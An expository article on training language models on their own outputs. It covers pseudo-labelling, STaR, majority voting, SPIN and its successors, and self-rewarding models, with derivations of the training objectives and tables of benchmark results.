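# Training language and vision-language models on their own outputs

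## How a model can learn from its own outputs

Self-training improves a machine-learning model using data that the model itself produced. For a language model, that data can be text it wrote, its judgments of that text, or how often its answers to the same question agree. Most methods repeat a cycle in which the current model generates data and is then trained on it. Each cycle is called a *round* (many papers say "iteration"). The main question is whether the model keeps improving with each round, or whether the gains level off or reverse.

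*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, a survey by Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), gives two reasons for interest in training models on their own outputs. Expert-written training data is scarce and expensive, and human feedback may stop being informative once a model matches the people who supervise it. The survey's definition of self-improvement requires only that the training loop run without continuous human supervision, so the loop can include teacher models, automatic checkers and separately trained scoring models. Here, an *outside signal* means any information in the loop that the model being trained did not produce. Much of the effort in reading this literature goes into finding these signals, because a model said to improve "by itself" often relies on an answer key.

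### A model as a set of probabilities

A language model takes a prompt $x$ and writes a response $y$ one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling procedure draws one. The probability of a whole response is the product of the steps:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

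A model defines a probability distribution over all possible responses to a prompt, so sampling ten times for the same question may give ten different responses. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine these probabilities, making some responses more likely and others less likely.

A vision-language model takes images as well as text, so its distribution is $\pi(y\mid x, I)$, where $I$ is the image. The mathematics below applies unchanged, and *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (2025) repeats the central derivation with a question and an image in place of the text-only prompt. With images, a fluent and plausible response can also be wrong because it describes things that the picture does not show. Researchers call this error hallucination.

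A model samples its answers from a distribution, so it can fail a problem on one attempt and solve it on another, which a single accuracy figure doesn't show. *Pass@k* is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) estimates it by drawing $n\ge k$ samples per problem, counting the $c$ correct ones, and averaging $1-\binom{n-c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$ over problems. The paper's programming model, Codex, solved 28.8% of a set of hand-written problems with one sample each and 70.2% with a hundred. For many problems, then, the model could already write a working program but usually didn't. Most self-training relies on this gap between what a model can produce and what it usually produces.

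### How training moves probability

The plainest method is supervised fine-tuning. Someone supplies prompts with target responses, and training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\log \pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

which raises the probability of each target. Since probabilities sum to one, everything else loses some.

Reinforcement learning needs no target, only a reward $r(x,y)$ for whatever the model wrote. Maximising reward alone is risky, because the model can drift to odd responses that happen to score well. The usual objective therefore charges for distance from the old model:

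$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The KL divergence is the average, over the new model's responses, of the logarithm of the ratio of each response's probability under the new model to its probability under the old one. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they differ more. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes this difference.

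This problem has an exact solution, which *Learning When to Think* (2026) derives in a few lines. Write the objective as a sum over responses, add a multiplier $\lambda$ to keep the probabilities summing to one, and set the derivative for each response to zero:

$$r(x,y)-\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}+1\right)+\lambda=0$$

Solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)\;\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

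where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the total one. New probability is proportional to old probability times the exponential of reward over $\beta$.

Because this formula multiplies the old model's probabilities, a response with zero probability stays at zero whatever its reward. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that as $\beta$ shrinks, the new model concentrates on the best-rewarded responses among those the old one could already produce. Real models rarely assign an exact zero, but a response with a one-in-a-billion chance will not be sampled in practice, so training never rewards it. The formula also holds regardless of where the reward comes from. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) makes this point about human preferences and automatic correctness checks, and interprets the result as a Bayesian update, with the old model as the prior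 and the exponentiated reward in place of evidence. A reward that the model computes for its own outputs fits the formula too, but this does not show that such a reward should count as evidence.

Often nobody has a numerical reward, only a preference pair: two responses to one prompt, one marked better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to train on such pairs without building a separate reward model. They start from the Bradley–Terry model, which puts the chance that a judge prefers response $y_w$ to $y_l$ at $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, with $\sigma$ the logistic function. Then they turn the solution above around, so that it gives the reward in terms of the model:

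$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The awkward term $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses and cancels in the difference. What remains is the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

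Each training step pushes the model towards the preferred response and away from the other. The push is strong when the model ranks the pair wrongly and fades once it ranks the pair correctly by a good margin. Without this weighting, training could make the model degenerate. Rafailov and colleagues assumed human labels, but the loss works on any pair, including one that the model labelled itself.

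### The four parts of a loop

A loop that trains a model on its own outputs needs prompts, responses, judgements that decide which responses to keep or how to score them, and usually target answers, which are the answers counted as correct. Each of these can come from the model being trained or from outside it. Yang and colleagues instead divide the loop into data acquisition, data selection, model optimisation, refinement at the time of use, and evaluation. Their division suits an engineer building a pipeline, but it groups prompts with responses, which obscures the difference between a model that answers human questions and one that also writes the questions.

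For example, a model might be given the prompt 47 + 38 + 26 from a human-written list and produce ten worked solutions. Six end in 111, two in 101 (a carrying error), one in 91 and one in 112. A majority vote picks 111 as the target answer, so the training program discards the other four solutions and fine-tunes the model on the six that end in 111. The prompt came from outside, but the model supplied the responses, the judgement and the target answer, and no one looked up the correct sum.

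The same vote can be used with the other training methods. A solution ending in 111 and one ending in 101 can form a preference pair for DPO, or each answer can get a reward of 1 if it matches the majority and 0 otherwise. With $\beta=0.5$, the formula multiplies the majority's share by $e^2\approx 7.4$ and then rescales, which raises the probability of 111 from 0.60 to 0.92.

On a harder question, five of ten samples might agree on one wrong answer, three might be right, and the other two might each give a different wrong answer. The same procedure then raises the probability of the common wrong answer from 0.50 to 0.88 and cuts that of the right answer from 0.30 to 0.07. The chance that at least one of three samples is right drops from about 66% to 20%. Agreement rises in both this case and the easier one, so it can't be used to tell them apart. Voting helps only if, over the whole set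 of questions, the majority is right more often than a single sample is, and *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) ties continued progress to keeping that advantage in every round. Voting also needs answers that a program can match exactly, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters, so it can't find a majority among essays. *Semantic Voting* (2025) aims to remove this restriction.

### Self-training before 2024

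In pseudo-labelling, the classic way for a model to learn from its own outputs, a classifier trained on a few labelled examples labels a large unlabelled set, and a new classifier is trained on both. *Revisiting Self-Training for Neural Sequence Generation* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea to a 1965 paper by Scudder. Yarowsky used it in 1995 to tell apart the senses of ambiguous words. Researchers generally believed that it helps only when a good fraction of the predictions are correct, because otherwise retraining reinforces the mistakes.

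A translation model can improve by training on its own translations, even though a weak one seldom gets a whole sentence right. Junxian He and colleagues trained an English–German model on 100,000 sentence pairs, had it translate the millions of English sentences left in the dataset, and then trained it further on only those translations. Its score on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 15.6 to 16.5. Fine-tuning it again on the original pairs raised the score to 17.5. A new model trained from scratch on the same translations and then fine-tuned on the original pairs reached 17.9. Over three rounds, the gain over the original model grew to about 3 points before the process converged.

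With large language models, the training data became step-by-step reasoning. *STaR* (2022) had a model solve problems step by step and trained it on the solutions that reached the known correct answer. When the model failed, *STaR* gave it the answer as a hint and had it produce reasoning that led to that answer. The first round worked only if the starting model already did better than chance, and GPT-2, a small model from 2019, could not improve this way even on arithmetic. Yes-or-no questions caused a different problem, since a model can guess the right answer by luck and its bad reasoning can then end up in the training data.

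The next step was to train without an answer key. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) had introduced majority voting over sampled solutions to improve accuracy without training, and had proposed low agreement as a sign of low confidence. In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022) used the vote to select training data. They sampled 32 solutions per question from a model with 540 billion parameters and fine-tuned it on those that reached the majority answer. On GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, single-answer accuracy rose from 56.5% to 73.5%, and accuracy with voting rose from 74.4% to 82.1%. Some majority answers were wrong, but these tended to have fewer votes and so contributed fewer training examples. People still supplied the questions and a few worked solutions for the model to imitate. When the model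 wrote its own questions from ten real ones, single-answer accuracy reached only 66.2%.

Two papers from Google DeepMind used an external signal to judge the model's outputs. *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Paine et al., 2023) alternated a "Grow" step, in which a translation model samples many outputs, with several "Improve" steps, which fine-tune it on the outputs that score above a rising threshold. The scores came from a separate reward model trained on human preferences. On German–English translation, the average reward rose from 70.9 to 77.8 after one Grow step and to 83.1 after two. Human raters preferred every version to the original but rated the version with one Grow step highest, so the second Grow step raised the reward without a matching gain in human ratings.

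In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) replaced the reward model with a pass-or-fail check, comparing mathematics answers with a key and running programs against tests. They also restarted from the original model each round to limit drift. On competition mathematics, accuracy was 41% after the second round and 41.9% after the third. A single round with three times the data gave 40.3%, so repetition helped slightly. On programming problems, the second round worsened results on the test problems while results on the training problems kept improving, which the researchers attributed to overfitting on a small problem set. On the same set of about 5,000 questions, with one solution each, the model learned more from its own correct solutions than from human-written ones. Singh and colleagues suggest that a model learns more easily from text close to what it would write itself.

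Around the same time, other methods had models judge their own answers in words. Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022) had a model revise its answers against written principles. *SELF* (Lu, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) trained a small open model, Vicuna-7b, to criticise its answers, rewrite them, and discard the rewrites it judged poor. Over three rounds, its GSM8K accuracy rose from 25.39% to 27.67%, 28.66% and 29.64%. However, Vicuna had learned to criticise from examples written by GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. When the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the examples instead, the first round added only 0.27 points, compared with 2.28 with GPT-4.

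| Work | Prompts | Responses | Judgements | Target answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | outside | model | none; every translation stays in | model, then 100,000 human translations |
| *STaR* | outside | model, with hints | match with answer key | outside |
| Huang and colleagues | outside (model in one variant) | model | model's majority vote | model |
| Gulcehre and colleagues | outside | model | outside reward model | none for sampled outputs; human translations stay in the mix |
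| Singh and colleagues | outside | model | answer key or program tests | outside |
| Lu and colleagues | outside, later generated from seed examples | model | model, taught by GPT-4 | model's own rewrites |

### Where the gain could come from

Where an answer key or a reward model does the judging, nobody need be surprised that the model improves. The translation result is stranger, and He and colleagues saw why. Suppose a model trains on a fair sample of its own outputs, all of them. The expected training step is an average, over responses drawn from $\pi$, of the gradient of $\log\pi$, and that average is always zero:

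$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)=\nabla\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)=\nabla 1=0$$

The model already fits its own outputs perfectly and has nothing to learn from them. Yet the score rose.

He and colleagues found the source of the gain by removing parts of the set-up. They had generated translations with beam search, which searches for high-probability sentences instead of sampling from the model's distribution, and had trained with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. Without either, the score after training on the model's own translations was 15.5, about where it began, as the argument implies. Dropout accounted for most of the gain. Their explanation is that noise pushes the model to give similar outputs for similar inputs, so a wrong prediction tends to be corrected when the predictions for similar inputs are right, though occasionally a right prediction becomes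 wrong. They checked this on a toy task in which a model learned to add two numbers below 100 from only 250 sums. Self-training followed by fine-tuning on the real sums cut the average error from 7.6 to 6.2, and randomly swapping the two numbers during self-training cut it to 4.5. The swap gave the model outside information, since the experimenters already knew that the order of the numbers doesn't affect their sum.

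Filtering is another way to make the expected update nonzero. If each response is weighted by a reward $r$, the same sum becomes $\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[r]$, the direction that raises expected reward. This direction comes entirely from how the responses are judged. The experiment by Huang and colleagues is therefore harder to explain, because the responses were judged by a vote among the model's own answers. The training used no information about the right answers, but it did use extra computation. Sampling 32 attempts at each question shows which answer the model favours overall, which a single attempt often misses. After training, a single answer was right 73.5% of the time, close to the 74.4% achieved by voting before this training. This suggests that the model learned to do in one attempt what it could already do with 32, by shifting towards the answers it already favoured. Later theory calls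 this shift sharpening. It does not fully explain the result, since voting with the trained model reached 82.1%.

If the gain arises this way, a second round helps only if the model can again recognize better answers than it usually produces, which isn't guaranteed. Lu and colleagues propose stopping when rewriting an answer no longer improves it. In their runs, rewritten answers scored 2.9 points higher than first answers before the first round, and 1.7, 1.2 and 1.7 points higher after the first, second and third rounds. Three rounds on one small model are too few to interpret these changes.

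## Self-play fine-tuning and the claim to turn weak models into strong ones (January 2024)

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduced SPIN, a method that distinguishes better answers from worse ones by comparing the model's answers with the same fixed set of good answers in every round. It starts from a model that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning on a dataset of prompts and answers. In each round, the current model answers the same prompts again, and training teaches it to prefer the dataset's answers to its own. SPIN requires no new data, and nobody checks which answer is better because the method assumes that the dataset's answer always is.

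### From two players to one loss

Chen and colleagues describe a round as a game between two versions of one model. The opponent is the old model $\pi_t$, which writes an answer $y'$ to a prompt $x$ whose answer in the dataset is $y$. The main player is a scoring function $f$ that should give high scores to the dataset's answers and low scores to the old model's. Training chooses $f$ to minimise

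$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(f(x,y)-f(x,y')\big)\big],\qquad \ell(t)=\log(1+e^{-t})$$

The loss $\ell$ is large when the model's answer scores higher than the dataset's, and close to zero when the dataset's answer scores higher by a wide margin. A linear loss would keep falling as that margin grew, so training would push the scores of the model's answers towards minus infinity.

The opponent then changes so that its answers score well under $f$, with a KL penalty for moving far from the old model. This is the usual reinforcement-learning objective, with $f$ as the reward and $\lambda$ in place of $\beta$, so the solution is $\pi_{\text{new}}\propto\pi_t\exp(f/\lambda)$.

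Done literally, each round would require training a scoring function and then training a language model against it. Chen and colleagues avoid this by allowing only scoring functions of the form

$$f_\theta(x,y)=\lambda\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the language model with some setting of its parameters. Putting this into the solution cancels both $\lambda$ and $\pi_t$ and leaves $\pi_{\text{new}}=\pi_\theta$. The model that best separates the two kinds of answer is therefore already the next opponent, and a single minimisation does both jobs:

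$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPIN}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\ell\!\left(\lambda\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}-\lambda\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)}{\pi_t(y'\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Since $\ell(t)=-\log\sigma(t)$, this is the DPO loss with the dataset's answer as the preferred response and the model's own answer as the rejected one. DPO needs someone to compare responses, whereas SPIN needs only the fine-tuning dataset. DPO also normally trains once on a fixed set of pairs with one fixed reference model, while SPIN generates new answers and replaces the reference model each round. Chen and colleagues also allow other loss functions, with which SPIN's loss would no longer resemble DPO's.

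SPIN's score measures only how much an answer looks like the dataset, unlike DPO's reward, which represents what a judge prefers. SPIN therefore trains the model against its own answer even when that answer is better than the one in the dataset.

### What the theorems establish

The first theorem describes when the process can stop. It assumes that $\ell$ is convex and decreasing, with a negative slope at zero, and that some setting of the parameters reproduces the dataset's distribution $\pi_{\text{data}}$ exactly. If the old model already matches $\pi_{\text{data}}$, leaving it unchanged minimises the loss for every $\lambda$. If it doesn't, another model has a lower loss for some $\lambda$.

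The first half follows from symmetry. When $y$ and $y'$ come from the same distribution, each pair is as likely to occur in one order as in the other. A model that gains a margin $d$ on one order loses $d$ on the other, and convexity gives $\ell(d)+\ell(-d)\ge 2\ell(0)$. For the second half, Chen and colleagues evaluate the loss at $\pi_\theta=\pi_{\text{data}}$. As $\lambda$ rises from zero, this loss starts to change at the rate

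$$\ell'(0)\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{data}}\|\pi_t)+\mathrm{KL}(\pi_t\|\pi_{\text{data}})\big]$$

which is negative whenever the two distributions differ, so a small enough $\lambda$ always leaves room for improvement. The theorem identifies a resting point. It doesn't prove that successive rounds get there.

The second theorem says how far one round moves. It applies to the logistic loss above and assumes that training finds the exact minimum and that the model can represent the result. Under those conditions

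$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_t(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

The best score for an answer is the logarithm of $\pi_{\text{data}}/\pi_t$, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Setting this equal to $\lambda\log(\pi_{t+1}/\pi_t)$ gives the formula.

In a simple example, a prompt has two possible answers, A and B, and $\lambda=2$. The dataset gives A 80% of the time and the model gives it 50% of the time. The odds on A are 4 to 1 in the dataset and 1 to 1 in the model, so after one round the model's odds become $1\times 4^{1/2}=2$ to 1, a probability of 0.667. Two more rounds give 0.739 and 0.771. Even with perfect training, the gains shrink from 0.167 to 0.072 to 0.032, because each round closes half of the remaining gap in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds). The probability never passes 0.8, so if A is the correct answer,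 the ideal end product of SPIN still gives B 20% of the time.

In general, each round multiplies the log-odds gap between the model and the target by $1-1/\lambda$. If $\lambda=1$, the model reaches the target in one round. If $\lambda$ is below 1, the model overshoots, and if it is below 0.5, the model ends up farther from the target than it began. Chen and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.1 in the first three rounds and 5.0 in the fourth. At $\lambda=0.1$ the multiplier is $-9$, so the ideal update would take the model in the example from 0.5 to 0.999999, and the following round would take it to practically zero. At $\lambda=5.0$, a round closes a fifth of the gap.

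*Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the KL divergence between the data and the model shrinks at least by the factor $1-1/\lambda$ each round. The proof requires $\lambda\ge 1$, so it covers only the last of the four rounds. In practice, training made two passes over the data with a very small learning rate and presumably stopped far short of the exact minimum. That would explain why the early rounds did not swing back and forth, but it also means that the second theorem barely applies to them.

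### The experiment

The starting model was zephyr-7b-sft-full. Hugging Face had made it by fine-tuning Mistral-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, on a set of 200,000 dialogues called UltraChat200k. Chen and colleagues drew 50,000 prompts from the same set and ran four rounds, numbered 0 to 3. From the second round on, they trained on the newly generated answers and those from the previous round. Each of these later rounds took about ten hours on eight GPUs.

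They tested the models on the six benchmarks of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard: ARC (school science), TruthfulQA (avoiding common misconceptions), Winogrande and HellaSwag (common sense), GSM8K (math word problems) and MMLU (questions from many academic subjects). All scores are percentages.

| Model | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | ARC | HellaSwag | Winogrande | MMLU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
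| Start | 26.76 | 43.73 | 60.41 | 82.85 | 74.19 | 60.92 | 58.14 |
| SPIN, round 1 | 35.10 | 49.18 | 63.40 | 84.38 | 72.69 | 60.03 | 60.80 |
| SPIN, round 2 | 35.78 | 55.17 | 65.19 | 84.96 | 72.30 | 59.34 | 62.12 |
| SPIN, round 3 | 38.06 | 54.91 | 65.96 | 85.41 | 73.56 | 59.93 | 62.97 |
| SPIN, round 4 | 38.97 | 54.90 | 65.87 | 85.54 | 73.72 | 59.99 | 63.16 |
| Start + one more epoch of fine-tuning | 25.85 | 44.39 | 57.76 | 81.69 | 75.77 | 57.89 | 57.23 |
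| Start + DPO | 33.43 | 55.19 | 63.65 | 84.44 | 72.61 | 58.52 | 61.31 |
| SPIN, round 4 + DPO | 37.98 | 60.07 | 66.47 | 86.17 | 78.06 | 59.68 | 64.05 |

The average rose by 2.66 points in the first round, then by 1.32, 0.85 and 0.19. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model had reached a limit, but they also cut the learning rate to a fifth for the last two rounds and increased $\lambda$ fiftyfold in the fourth. These changes may explain some of the levelling off.

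More than three quarters of the total gain came from GSM8K and TruthfulQA. Scores on Winogrande and MMLU ended slightly below where they began, so there is little sign that the model gained general knowledge. Part of what it learned was a cautious style of answering. When asked how commuters in Southampton travel, the starting model gave precise percentages that it had probably made up. The dataset's answer said that it had no current data and named buses as the traditional choice, and after one round the model answered in the same way. But this caution was sometimes superficial. When asked about economic growth in Horsham, a town in southern England, the model after round 3 said it had no recent data, then quoted a growth forecast to one decimal place from a supposed 2019 report.

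Scores also rose on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions whose answers GPT-4 grades out of 10. The starting model scored 5.94, then 6.46, 6.65 and 6.78 after the first three rounds. The last two scores are above the 6.57 of Vicuna-13b, a model nearly twice its size. The changes were smaller on three tasks from the BIG-Bench collection. Causal judgement rose from 56.15 to 59.36 and spotting formal fallacies from 49.6 to 51.2, but sports understanding fell from 96.0 to 94.4.

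The most informative comparison is with an extra epoch of ordinary fine-tuning (one more pass over the dialogues), which used the same source of answers but lowered the average to 57.23. In this set-up, the model's own answers were therefore useful as examples of what to avoid. Generating fresh answers also helped. When Chen and colleagues kept training on the first round's pairs, the score levelled off below that of the second round. Two later papers on SPIN's successors report the same result for their own methods, and both attribute it to the old rejected answers becoming less informative as the model improves.

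The DPO model had trained on about 62,000 preference pairs rated by GPT-4. SPIN scored lower than that model after one round and higher after two. Running DPO after the fourth round of SPIN added another 0.89 points and raised the TruthfulQA score by more than 5, so GPT-4's preferences still provided information that four rounds of self-play had not.

### Weak, strong and human

The "human" answers in the SPIN experiment came from a stronger language model. Chen and colleagues call the original dataset human-annotated and write that SPIN needs no help from humans or stronger models beyond it, but they also state that OpenAI's Turbo models generated UltraChat's dialogues. SPIN therefore moved a small model closer to the Turbo models' answers, and the comparison with DPO was between two kinds of help from OpenAI's models. Every round used the Turbo models' answers, and only the rejected answers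 came from the small model itself.

The terms "weak" and "strong" come from older work on boosting, which showed that many weak classifiers, each slightly better than guessing, can be combined into one that is as accurate as desired. Chen and colleagues cite that work as an inspiration but don't prove a comparable result. Their "weak" model was a competent seven-billion-parameter chatbot, and fine-tuning it into the "strong" one raised its average score by about five points.

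The comparison with game-playing programs has a similar limit. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero could become stronger than any human by playing against itself because the rules of Go decide the winner however good the players get. In SPIN, the answer from the dataset always wins, so a model stops improving once it matches the dataset, and training would make a better model worse. Chen and colleagues concede that a fixed target "inherently imposes a ceiling" and suggest a target that changes over time. The survey *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes SPIN as a form of imitation that recovers a "demonstration-level policy", meaning a model about as good as its examples. Li and colleagues draw the same conclusion from their theory and extend it to other self-play methods, whose ceiling depends on what they imitate.

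Later experiments also cast doubt on how much SPIN adds to ordinary fine-tuning. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, reran SPIN from the same starting model and measured it on ten benchmarks, several of them different from the original six. The average rose from 38.56 to 40.07 in the first round, then went to 39.84, 41.14, 40.92 and 40.62 in the next four. Supervised fine-tuning on the same 50,000 dialogues reached 40.65, a little below SPIN's best round, and on all 200,000 it reached 42.01. These gains from supervised fine-tuning contradict the original finding that more of it does harm. On GSM8K, further fine-tuning raised the score from 25.85 to 42.25 in this experiment but lowered it by about a point in the original one. The cause of the difference is unclear.

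Li and colleagues compared SPIN with ordinary fine-tuning on newer models, using 50,000 dialogues for each and five random seeds. Three rounds of SPIN scored within 0.2 points of ordinary fine-tuning on Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-14B and Mistral-7B, averaged over ARC, MMLU, HellaSwag and Winogrande. SPIN did somewhat better on GSM8K, with 86.31 against 85.67 on Qwen3-4B and 39.13 against 36.94 on Mistral-7B. These advantages are much smaller than the original paper's six-point lead over an extra epoch of ordinary fine-tuning.

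### Attempts to repair the loss

Several new versions of SPIN are designed to make its progress more stable from round to round. An early example, *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* (2024), added a penalty for moving away from the original model and drew the rejected answers from a mixture of past models. Both changes improved the results.

*SPACE* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) attributes the instability to SPIN's loss, which depends only on the difference between two scores. If the model writes exactly the dataset's answer, the difference is zero for every possible model and the pair provides no training signal. The paper also claims that any model becomes optimal once the gap between the model and the dataset closes. This holds when the two answers are identical, but two matching distributions still produce different answers on most draws. In that case the symmetry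 argument behind SPIN's first theorem applies, and with the logistic loss every other model does worse than the current one. The signal still weakens as the model approaches the target, which can be enough to make training unstable.

A loss based on differences has another side effect, which Wang and colleagues observed in training. The score of the dataset's answers went down under SPIN. The margin grew only because the score of the model's own answers went down faster. Both kinds of answer were becoming less likely, and since probabilities sum to one, the lost probability must have gone to answers that were in neither group. SPACE avoids this by scoring each answer separately, as a classifier would:

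$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPACE}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y)\big)+\log\sigma\big(-r(x,y')\big)\big],\qquad r(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}$$

The first term rewards the model for making the dataset's answer more likely, regardless of how the other answer's likelihood changes. On Mistral-7B, which began at an average of 48.42, SPIN peaked at 49.33 in the third round and ended at 48.57. SPACE rose from 50.18 in its first round to 52.43 in its fifth.

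T-SPIN, the method in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, keeps the differences but adds a third answer $y_0$, written by the original model before any self-play. It trains the model to prefer the dataset's answer to the current model's, and the current model's to $y_0$. The second comparison still gives a training signal when the signal from the first has become weak. T-SPIN also removes the old model from the score, because in SPIN nearly half of the training examples had a higher score but a lower probability under the new model. T-SPIN's average on the ten tests rose in every round and reached 43.47. Almost nine tenths of the gain over the starting model came from two tests, GSM8K and IFEval. IFEval checks whether a response follows explicit instructions about its form, and the starting model had scored only 2.76% on it.

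Li and colleagues address a different weakness of SPIN, which is that it places no limit on how large its scores can become. In their runs, the size of SPIN's training updates began near $10^4$ and fell to about $10^{-4}$. Their version, SPIF, pulls the scores of the dataset's answers towards $+0.5$ and those of the model's answers towards $-0.5$, which kept the updates between about 10 and 100. After three rounds, SPIF beat ordinary fine-tuning by about 1.8 points on Qwen3-4B and 0.7 on Qwen3-14B.

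In *IRIS*, Liao, Wu and colleagues (2026) put these losses into one mathematical family and reran each from zephyr-7b-sft-full with 50,000 dialogues. Their method, also called IRIS, focuses on the most informative examples while the model is far from the target and weights examples more evenly as it gets closer. The starting model averaged 38.35 over ten benchmarks, and supervised fine-tuning on all 200,000 dialogues gave an average of 41.99.

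| Method | Change to SPIN | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Best of five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | none | 40.08 | 39.77 | 41.17 | 40.77 | 41.17 |
| SPACE | scores each answer separately | 41.10 | 41.48 | 41.88 | 42.21 | 42.40 |
| SPIF | keeps scores within limits | 40.64 | 41.69 | 42.40 | 42.18 | 42.40 |
| T-SPIN | adds the original model's answers | 39.90 | 42.51 | 42.90 | 43.36 | 43.56 |
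| IRIS | adapts the weighting of examples | 40.90 | 43.12 | 43.77 | 44.28 | 44.57 |

In Liao and colleagues' results, SPIN scored below supervised fine-tuning, although they write that every self-play method surpassed it. The other four self-play methods did, with a quarter of the dialogues. IRIS reached 42.53 with only 26,000 dialogues and two rounds.

Better losses prevented the late decline in most cases, but the gains still shrank. After its first round, IRIS gained 2.22 points, then 0.65, 0.51 and 0.29. Li and colleagues ran SPIF for six rounds on Qwen3-4B and saw little improvement after the third. Using three generated answers per prompt instead of one put SPACE about a point ahead in the first round, but by the third round both averaged 51.83. With seven answers, the average was 51.75. These results fit a process that approaches a fixed target. Liao and colleagues name the fixed target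 as a limitation of every existing self-play method, including theirs.

*Dynamic Noise Preference Optimization* (2025) no longer assumes that the dataset's answer is always better than the model's. As the model improved, its answers were more often the better ones, so SPIN trained on many pairs with the worse answer marked as better. The new method relabels the pairs by quality and adds trainable noise to keep the model from stagnating. Applied to SPIN's models on Zephyr-7B, it improved on plain SPIN in each of three rounds. Relabelling helped most in the second round, when the model's answers were most often better than the dataset's. But relabelling requires a way to judge which answer is better, which SPIN does not need.

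## Models that judge their own answers (2024 to 2025)

SPIN is limited by its fixed set of preferred answers. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had the model grade its own answers instead. The highest- and lowest-graded answers become a preference pair, so the preferred answers can get better as the model improves. The grading might improve too, because the same network writes and grades the answers.

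### How self-rewarding works

Yuan and colleagues started from Llama 2 70B, a base model from Meta that had not yet been trained to act as an assistant. They fine-tuned it on data from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations in which people wrote several answers to a prompt and ranked them. The researchers used 3,200 prompts with top-ranked answers to train the model to follow instructions, and 1,630 other examples to train it to grade answers. An earlier version of the model had written the gradings, and they kept only those that ranked the answers in the same order as people had.

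Each round then has five steps:

1. A separate, fixed model writes new prompts in the style of eight examples.
2. The current model writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model grades each answer out of five, three times over, and a program averages the grades. The rubric adds one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise, and asks for a short justification before the score.
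4. The answers with the highest and lowest averages form a preference pair. If all four tie, the program drops the prompt.
5. DPO trains the model on these pairs, and the resulting model starts the next round.

If four answers have average scores of 4.67, 4.33, 4.00 and 3.33, for instance, the first and last form the pair and the middle two are not used. The first round produced 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942. Yuan and colleagues count three iterations, but the first is the initial fine-tuning, so the model trained on its own judgements only twice.

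The rejected answers were essential. When the researchers instead fine-tuned the model on 11,254 of its answers with perfect scores, it won 29% of comparisons with the baseline and lost 30%.

### What the first experiment found

AlpacaEval 2.0 uses GPT-4 to compare a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The model won 9.94% of these comparisons before self-training, 15.38% after one round and 20.44% after two. Llama 2-Chat 70B, which Meta had built from the same base model with over a million human annotations, won 13.87%. Yuan and colleagues also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written them, and found that the model's advantage over a baseline grew with each round.

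The model also became better at grading. On Open Assistant answers held out from training, it ranked pairs of answers the same way people did 78.7% of the time before self-training, 80.4% after one round and 81.7% after two.

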